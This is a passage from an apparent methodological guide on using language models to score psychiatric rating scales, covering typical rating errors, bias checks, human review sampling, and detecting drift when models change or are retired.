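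Models sometimes add a condition to the rubric, like the crisis-chat model that counted suicidal thoughts only when there was also a plan. They can also give scores outside the permitted range, as GPT-4o did on some insomnia and bodily-symptom items in Chang and colleagues' study. A program can reject out-of-range scores, but finding an added condition requires reading the model's explanation. This is easier if the model has to copy the rubric line for its chosen score, because a reader can then compare the explanation with that line.

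Whether a rater should count a symptom with a physical cause can depend on the scale. Kim and colleagues' models mistook physical symptoms for psychiatric ones 30 times and scored too high every time. Tiredness from chemotherapy is a typical difficult case. Counting it would be correct on the PHQ-9, which asks how often someone has felt tired, whatever the cause. A prompt for rating patients with a physical illness should state whether to count such symptoms.

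### Past symptoms scored as current

All 23 timing errors in the Korean study made the score too high, probably because a cancer patient's worst weeks often come after the diagnosis, and a model that counts those weeks as current can only add symptoms. The prompt specified the last one to two weeks, and the models had the relevant excerpt, so timing errors are probably more common with life histories or therapy sessions.

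A quotation in the past tense, or one tied to an event, such as "after the operation", can be a sign that the model scored a past symptom as current. The prompt can ask for the time of each symptom in a separate field and allow "unclear" as an answer. A program can then list every score above 0 where the time is past or unclear.

### One overall impression spread over every item

A rater's general impression of someone may affect their scores on every item, which psychologists call a halo effect. A patient who sounds miserable might get high severity scores for appetite and concentration problems as well as for low mood. High correlations between items don't prove a halo effect, because these symptoms do tend to occur together.

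*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in essay grading as the correlation left between a rater's partial scores after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and rater severity. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five skills. When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a separate request, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop in five of the six. This is a good reason to rate each symptom with its own prompt, although the model still reads the same gloomy transcript each time, and its tone could affect every rating.

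Human raters also show halo. On two sets of English essays, the models' median halo was 0.19 and 0.37, while trained human raters had values between 0.36 and 0.59. These values depend heavily on how halo is calculated. When Sunkavalli analysed the same human raters without the models, their values were between 0 and 0.26. Halo figures from different studies are therefore not comparable.

### Scores pulled towards the middle

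Models often avoid the ends of a scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score 597 clock drawings, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. There were about 100 drawings for each score. The models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. Showing GPT-5 five scored examples at each level didn't remove the effect, and neither did taking the clinical terms out of the prompt.

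Some of this overrating is unavoidable, because any error on a true 0 has to be upwards. But image models trained on scored drawings came closer to the human distribution, so the rest seems to come from the language models themselves. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score 92% of the time, but that figure hides the overrating because it counts a 1 for a true 0 as agreement.

The tendency to avoid the lowest and highest scores is less regular in text than in these drawings. Sunkavalli found it in two of four sets of English essays, no sign of it in the third, and the opposite in the fourth. When GPT-4 rated depression from essays, it almost never gave a PHQ-9 item the highest score, 3. Comparing how often the model and the human raters use each score, especially the lowest and the highest, is enough to detect the problem. Subtracting a constant can't correct it, because scores for mild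 cases need to go down and scores for severe cases need to go up.

### Scores that are too high overall

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared ratings from four models and three human experts in the MentalAlign-70k dataset. The raters scored seven qualities, from 1 to 5, of 10,000 replies to people seeking mental health support. Chatbots wrote nine-tenths of the replies. The models' average scores were higher than the experts' in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and quality. The gap was largest for empathy, at 0.58 to 0.82 points.

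For safety, the gap was only 0.12 to 0.25 points, but the experts' average was about 4.7, which left little room for higher ratings. The models' safety rankings of the chatbots were also poor (consistency ICCs of 0.26 to 0.69), partly because most of the chatbots had similar scores, close to 5.

The study rated replies, not patients, and a high score means something different in each case. Overrating a chatbot's empathy makes the rating too lenient, while overrating a patient's depression overstates the illness. Model ratings aren't always lenient, since 11 of Sunkavalli's 12 models scored the Brazilian essays below the human reference scores. In depression ratings, Claude 3.5 and Gemini scored the Korean patients too high, while GPT-4 scored the essay writers too low, so the direction of the error has to be measured for each configuration.

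### Suicidal thoughts

Fodor and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models more cautious about suicidal content. Such caution could raise scores if a model treats a figure of speech as a risk, or lower them if it counts only explicit statements. GPT-4.1 did badly on the suicide item in the drug-trial interviews, but GPT-4o did well on it in Chang and colleagues' ten simulated interviews. Its ICC with the scripted scores was 0.94, higher than on 15 of the other 20 items.

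A researcher can test this with a dozen short passages that have known answers, such as a joke ("this queue is killing me"), a clear denial, a wish not to wake up, an attempt years ago and a current plan. On real transcripts, the average difference from the human score on this item shows whether the model tends to rate higher or lower than people do. A clinician should read any transcript that mentions suicide, whatever its score.

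### Differences between groups of people

A test for bias should compare the gap between the model's score and the criterion across groups. A higher average score for one group isn't evidence of bias, because that group may be more depressed.

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, had GPT-4o-mini classify the DAIC-WOZ participants as depressed or not. With one example in the prompt, sensitivity was 0.81 for women and 0.74 for men. Their fairness measure compares only sensitivity, so its high score of 0.93 out of 1 doesn't reflect a larger gap in false alarms. Balanced accuracy was 0.79 for women and 0.69 for men, which implies that the model wrongly flagged about 23% of the women and 36% of the men who did not have depression.

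An instruction to treat people equally narrowed the gap in sensitivity between women and men. Neither that instruction nor extra examples reduced the differences between ethnic groups. The ethnic groups were too small for firm conclusions. Only three of the 28 Hispanic participants had depression, so missing one more of them lowers sensitivity by 33 percentage points. The seven-point gap between women and men also amounts to only one or two people.

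For language, *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ratings of depression severity in English and Chinese.

| Model and language | Exact matches | Too high | Too low | Average error, in severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 45% | 37% | 19% | +0.29 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 43% | 35% | 22% | +0.21 |
| Qwen3, English | 45% | 43% | 12% | +0.49 |
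| Qwen3, Chinese | 42% | 43% | 15% | +0.45 |

Both models rated severity too low about three percentage points more often in Chinese. The difference between the models was larger than the difference between the languages.

*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the psychosis study by Chen, Horga and Escola, describes using an English prompt on interviews that were mostly in Spanish or Korean. For semi-structured interviews, the ICC was 0.70, close to the 0.73 for English. The model's totals were too low by 2.3 points for Korean and 1.3 for English, but the Korean figure has a standard error of 1.7, so the two may not differ.

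Few clinics have enough patients in every group for such comparisons. Researchers can instead rewrite some transcripts in another dialect, or change only the details that reveal the speaker's sex, and have the model rate both versions. Any consistent difference in the ratings is then due to the wording, though this doesn't test whether people in the two groups describe depression differently.

### Whether a better explanation means a better score

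Kim and colleagues asked three newer models to grade every explanation from 1 to 5 on how specifically it cited the transcript, how complete its structure was, how well the score followed from the interpretation, and how far it went beyond what the patient had said.

Claude 3.5's explanations had the most specific citations and the most complete structure. GPT-4o's ranked last on both, but its ratings agreed best with the psychiatrists'. Within each model, ratings with better-structured explanations tended to have larger errors. For GPT-4o and Claude, so did ratings with more specific citations. Errors tended to be smaller when the score followed consistently from the interpretation, and larger when the explanation went further beyond the transcript.

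This doesn't show that good structure causes errors, because difficult cases probably need more explanation and also produce more disagreement. The graders were themselves models, and their agreement with psychiatrists was moderate to good (ICCs of 0.65 to 0.82) but was checked on only ten patients. Still, these results give reviewers no reason to trust a rating because its explanation is neat and full of quotations.

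### A real quotation that doesn't support the score

A program that finds a quotation in the transcript can still pass a wrong rating. Suppose a patient says the following (the example is invented):

> I was up till three most nights when my dad was dying. That's two years ago now. I drop off fine these days.

A model scores the PHQ-9 sleep item as 2, "more than half the days", and quotes "I was up till three most nights". A program that checks whether the quotation is in the transcript passes the rating, but the quotation must also support everything a score of 2 implies.

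| Claim behind the score | Does the quotation support it? |
|---|---|
| The patient is describing themselves | Yes |
| The problem is trouble sleeping | Yes |
| It happened on more than half the days | Yes, "most nights" |
| It happened in the past two weeks | No, the next sentence dates it to two years ago |

The correct score is 0. If the patient's other items add up to 8, the mistake raises the total to 10, a positive screen.

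*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' quotations support their claims when they answer medical questions from clinical guidelines. It had 14 models answer 222 questions, with a quotation for every claim. A program checked whether each quotation was in the guideline, and another model judged whether it fully supported the claim. Claude Opus 5 gave a real quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

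In most failures, the quotation supported part of the claim. One answer included the claim that a pregnant woman should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but the quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose. When a model searched the guideline sections again for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A failed check therefore often reflects a poor quotation rather than a false claim.

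The method can be used for symptom ratings, but these rates don't carry over, because a sentence of medical advice can contain many more details than a score. Telling the models that quotations must support every point of a claim improved the results for most of them, and a rating prompt can ask for evidence of the symptom, its frequency and its timing. When matching quotations, the program should ignore differences in capital letters and punctuation, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues' did. Their program also accepted quotations with words left out in the middle, which is risky for ratings because a missing word could be "not". Showing the reviewer the sentences before and after the quotation would also help, and would have exposed the sleep error at once.

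### Letting the model answer "not enough information"

In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, the raters could mark each of 100 symptoms as absent, present or not assessable, and a panel of three experts set the correct answers. Rating nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness, depends on watching the patient. GPT-5.1 had only transcripts, so it sensibly marked these symptoms as not assessable in 17 of 27 cases. The clinicians who watched the videos had less reason to do so.

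In other cases, GPT-5.1 overused the "not assessable" option. Of its 84 errors, 28 were symptoms it rated this way although the experts had judged them absent. Based on the clinicians' most common answer to each item, 44 of their 69 errors were definite answers where the experts thought the interview didn't allow one. GPT-5.1 also made this mistake 33 times, so the option reduces guessing but doesn't eliminate it.

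Clinicians can use the items marked not assessable as a list of questions for the next appointment. Researchers who need total scores have to decide how to handle the missing ratings, just as they do with unmentioned symptoms.

### Review by a second model or a person

A second model can usefully check whether a quotation supports a claim. In the guideline study, two of the researchers each judged 70 cases without seeing the model's verdicts. Kappa was 0.85 between the two researchers, and 0.86 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. It makes sense to give the second model the rubric and the passage but not the first model's score, so that it can't simply accept that score.

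Having a second model rate the whole interview is less useful, because models tend to disagree with clinicians about the same items. The 303 ambiguous disagreements in the Korean study came from 170 items, so on average 1.8 of the three models differed from the psychiatrist on each of those items.

A model may do better as a tie-breaker between people. The study of 108 clinicians simulated this for ratings on which two clinicians disagreed. GPT-5.1's rating was correct in 69% of these cases for the depression interview, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia. A board-certified clinician's rating was correct in 63%, 68% and 59%, and a random choice between the two original ratings in 41% to 46%. The GPT-5.1 figures probably overstate its accuracy, because it was chosen for its results on the same three interviews.

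Human review is the most reliable remedy, but the errors it can find depend on which cases are reviewed. In the Korean study, reviewing every item that GPT-4o scored as clinically significant would have meant reading about 780 of the 3,931 ratings, or a fifth. It would have caught all 142 scores that were too high but none of the 106 that were too low.

Finding missed symptoms requires a fairly large random sample of the low scores. GPT-4o missed a clinically significant symptom in about 3.4% of the items it scored 0 or 1. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 60 such items has about a one-in-eight chance of finding no misses. As a rule of thumb, if a reviewer finds no errors among *n* randomly chosen ratings, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 ratings and 1% for 300. Reviewers, like the original raters, should score each item before they see the model's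 answer.

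## Keeping the scale constant over time

A clinic that rates its patients every month needs a score of 12 in June to mean the same as a 12 in January. Rubric drift is a gradual or sudden change in the standard a rater applies while the written rubric stays the same. It can make patients seem to recover or get worse when only the rater's standard has changed.

### Drift in human raters

Psychologists named this problem observer drift long before language models existed. In 1977, Alan Kazdin listed it among the factors that can distort agreement between observers. Two people who rate together can drift in the same direction, so they may still agree closely after both have moved away from their original standard.

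Clinical trials control drift by testing their raters repeatedly. In *EFFORT-D*, a trial of running therapy for depression, the assessors met every month to rate a patient from outside the trial on the Hamilton scale. If their totals differed by more than two points, they received more training. Under the protocol of *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, a coordinator re-rates each assessor's recorded interviews until the two agree on more than 80% of ratings, and repeats this every four to six months.

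Drug companies often pay an outside firm to review the recordings. Targum and Catania (2019), in *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder*, compared 3,736 MADRS scores from five trials with those of a second rater, who heard the interview without knowing the first score or which visit it came from. The ICC was 0.947, but 6.7% of the pairs differed by more than six points. The firm telephoned the raters whose scores were often far off. Nearly all of them scored closer to the second rater afterwards, and three had to leave the trials.

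Giving raters feedback seems to help, though the evidence is weak. Baldwin, Avrumson and colleagues (2015), in *Examining the Impact of Ongoing Assessment Feedback on Site Rater Performance*, found that errors in a schizophrenia trial fell from 4.0 to 1.2 per visit once raters received written corrections. The study had no comparison group, and the error count included procedural slips such as missing notes.

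### When the researcher's criteria move

A researcher's standard can shift even when the model stays the same. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people who build software with language models graded what GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from tweets. Five reinterpreted their criteria as they went. Two at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more answers, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns.

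The study calls this criteria drift. Participants had at most 40 minutes, but the researchers doubt that more time would have settled their criteria, because people were adapting them to the model's output. A psychologist revising a depression prompt could drift in the same way. After reading twenty explanations in which the model infers tiredness from broken sleep, the psychologist may start to find the inference reasonable and score the remaining texts that way too.

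*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reading the disagreements, correcting wrong human labels, revising the prompt or even the task, and running the model again. This finds real mistakes, but it can also raise agreement when the model has not improved. Suppose a clinician and a model agree on 80 of 100 texts. The clinician rechecks the other 20 and changes five scores to match the model's. Agreement is now 85%, but the clinician has not rechecked the first 80 texts, where the clinician and the model may both be wrong.

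A review of disagreements is fairer if it mixes in a random sample of agreements and hides the model's scores from the reviewer. If the review changes the rubric, the new rule has to apply to every text, including those already scored. The final test then needs texts that were not used in the revision, as in Pimentel and Meyer's two-stage protocol.

### Many texts in one conversation

Scoring many texts in one conversation is cheaper than starting a new one each time, but the model then predicts each score from text that includes the earlier answers. Temkit (2026) tested the effect of earlier answers in *AMEL*, using 12 models and 84,088 requests. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a forum comment was appropriate, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers.

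Earlier answers in the same conversation changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The change was about twice as large for cases that a model answered inconsistently even in a new conversation. In depression screening, those would tend to be the people near the threshold. Five earlier questions had as much effect as 50, so shorter batches don't solve the problem.

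Temkit describes the shift as towards the earlier majority, but by the paper's definition the negative average score would mean a shift away from it. The size of the effect is therefore clearer than its direction. The effect could also be much smaller than reported, because a program failed to read 7% of the answers, and the effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

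Opinions included in the prompt can also change scores. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that feedback from a previous judge raised scores in every configuration tested. It therefore makes sense to leave last month's score and the clinician's comments out of the prompt.

Scores for different qualities of the same text can also correlate too closely. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 graded summaries for four qualities in a single answer, its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human graders. GPT-4 is now an old model, but this is another reason to request a score for each symptom separately.

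Researchers should score each text in a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats turned off, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. They should also shuffle the texts, because the model itself might change partway through the work. If a team scores all the pre-treatment interviews first and then all the post-treatment ones, such a change would look like an effect of the treatment. If the order is random, the change affects both groups about equally.

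### When the provider changes or retires the model

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) gave early evidence that hosted models change, by comparing versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a few months apart. Providers now publish dated versions of many models, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", and researchers who request a dated version are not moved to a newer one without notice.

Some model names can't be pinned to a dated version. Temkit found that "deepseek-chat" pointed to DeepSeek V4 Flash on the day of testing, and that Anthropic's model list had no dated names for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Even with a dated name, a researcher can't inspect the weights on the company's servers.

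Providers also retire dated versions. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies, has committed to preserving the weights, and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, but it announced on October 14, 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. Fine-tuned versions shut down along with the models they are based on.

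These dates already affect the studies described earlier. Fodor and colleagues prompted three models. Anthropic retired one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from its own platforms on November 30, 2026, and another, GPT-4.1, will be available for only a few more weeks. The third, Llama 3.3 70B, will remain usable because anyone can keep a copy of its weights.

A study that has to run for years is therefore safest with an open model on the team's own computers, provided the model agrees well enough with clinicians. The team should keep the software as well as the weights, because a different program or a compressed copy of the model can change screening decisions, as the section on models and wording showed.

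Whichever model it uses, the team should save, with every score, the details that a published report needs, such as the model name, date and settings. The team should also save with them the full prompt and its version number, the software version and the model's unedited output.

The prompt belongs in the team's own files, because a provider may stop storing it. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for prompts that customers had stored on its servers. Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic, for example, removed temperature from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026.

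### Re-scoring an anchor set

If a clinic's average depression score rises in winter, the patients may be more depressed or the rater may have become stricter. The clinic can't tell which from new patients' scores alone, but it can check the rater by rescoring a fixed set of texts, called an anchor set, at intervals. The texts don't change, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the rater.

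Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the idea on automatic monitoring of chatbot replies, using anchors that people had rated in advance. When the rating model changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs, and the program never attributed it to the chatbot.

To test for drift, a researcher subtracts each anchor text's original score from its new one and averages the differences. Suppose there are 50 texts and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the average is 2/√50, or 0.28 points, and the smallest average shift that differs clearly from zero at the 95% level is

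1.96 × 2 / √50 = 0.55 points

This test would detect a real shift of exactly 0.55 points only about half the time, because the observed average is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. The last column of the table shows the smallest real shift that the test would detect four times out of five.

| Anchor texts | Observed shift that counts as clear | Real shift found four times in five |
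|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Even a half-point shift may matter near a threshold. At the rate Lin found for offsets, a shift of 0.55 points would add about seven flagged people in every 100.

The standard deviation of 2 points may come entirely from run-to-run variation. In the earlier example of eight near ties, the total had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 × √2, or about 2 points. In that case, scoring every anchor text five times on each occasion and averaging the scores would cut the detectable shift from 0.55 to about 0.25 points.

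Frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If each monthly check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a clinic would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Li found that a common industry method, which repeats the test with every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. With 12 planned checks a year, a simple correction is to require a shift of about 0.81 points instead of 0.55. Li's own method allows checks at any time without increasing the false alarm rate.

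The anchor texts should come from the clinic's own patients, cover the whole range of severity and include plenty from people near the threshold. They also need human ratings and, like validation texts, should not be used to revise the prompt.

### The same average with different people on top

The scale can change even when the average doesn't. If a new version of a model scores 25 of the 50 anchor texts two points higher and the other 25 two points lower, the average shift is 0 and the standard deviation of the differences is about 2, so the test above detects no shift. Yet a person's score may move from 11 to 9 or from 9 to 11, which reverses the screening result at a threshold of 10.

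Zhang and Yang (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, 2026) found this pattern when they replaced three open models with their successors. The models rated machine learning research proposals, so the sizes of the shifts may not apply to ratings of depression, but the kinds of change could. In the table, a positive shift means the new version was stricter, and the last column shows how much of the top 30% of proposals changed.

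| Change of version | Average shift, in standard deviations | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | 59% |

Part of the turnover would have occurred between two runs of the same version. Beyond that, the new versions added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Gemma's average score still shifted the least, because its new version scored the weakest third of the proposals much lower and the strongest third higher, and these changes nearly cancelled out.

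Mistral's successor gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so a person reading only the explanations would not have noticed the problem.

Zhang and Yang suggest a different response to each kind of failure. If the new version gives most texts the same score, researchers shouldn't use it. If it changes the order of the texts more than repeated runs of one version do, they should score the old texts again or keep the old model. If only the average has moved, correcting for the shift is enough. Zhang and Yang treat one score covering more than half of the texts as a warning sign of the first failure. That rule would wrongly flag a model that rates rare symptoms, where most scores should be 0, so it is safer there to compare the new scores with the old version's scores and the human ratings.

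### Moving to a new model

Before a model is retired, the clinic should score the anchor set with both the old and new versions. It can then compare the scores with the human ratings to see which version is closer to the clinicians. A newer model isn't always better. For example, GPT-5 matched the essay writers' own scores slightly less well than GPT-4 did.

If the two versions rank the texts in nearly the same order, a simple formula links the new scale to the old one:

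linked score = old average + (old SD / new SD) × (new score − new average)

Suppose the old model's anchor scores have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 5, and the new model's have a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 6. A patient who scores 16 with the new model then has a linked score of 11 + (5/6) × (16 − 13) = 13.5 on the old model's scale.

Linking corrects the average score better than it corrects individual scores. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line correction removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores had changed. When Zhang and Yang moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions put 33% of the proposals on different sides of the cutoff, and a correction based on the anchor texts reduced this to 19%. The anchor texts also understated the change, since their scores shifted by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 in the full collection.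 Any link is also worth testing on a few dozen ordinary texts.

Rescoring all the old texts with the new model is better if the clinic still has them. A research team can avoid the problem by collecting every text first and then scoring them all within a few days.

If the old texts are gone, the record should clearly mark the change of model. A patient's chart, for example, can show a line at the date of the change and both models' scores for a session near that date. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, note that changes in scoring can bias estimates of how much test-takers have changed, including when an improved version replaces an automatic scoring program.

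The link has its own margin of error, about half a point either way in the example with 50 anchor texts. This error shifts every patient's score in the same direction, so averaging over a thousand patients doesn't reduce it. A study that compares groups before and after the break has to add it to its other sources of error.

A clinic also needs to decide how it will treat the scores it has already recorded if a check fails. West, Daniel and colleagues (2014) advise trial sponsors to decide before a study starts what will happen to the earlier data of a rater who no longer meets the standard. For a model, the doubtful scores are those recorded since the last check it passed, so monthly checks limit them to about a month of scores.
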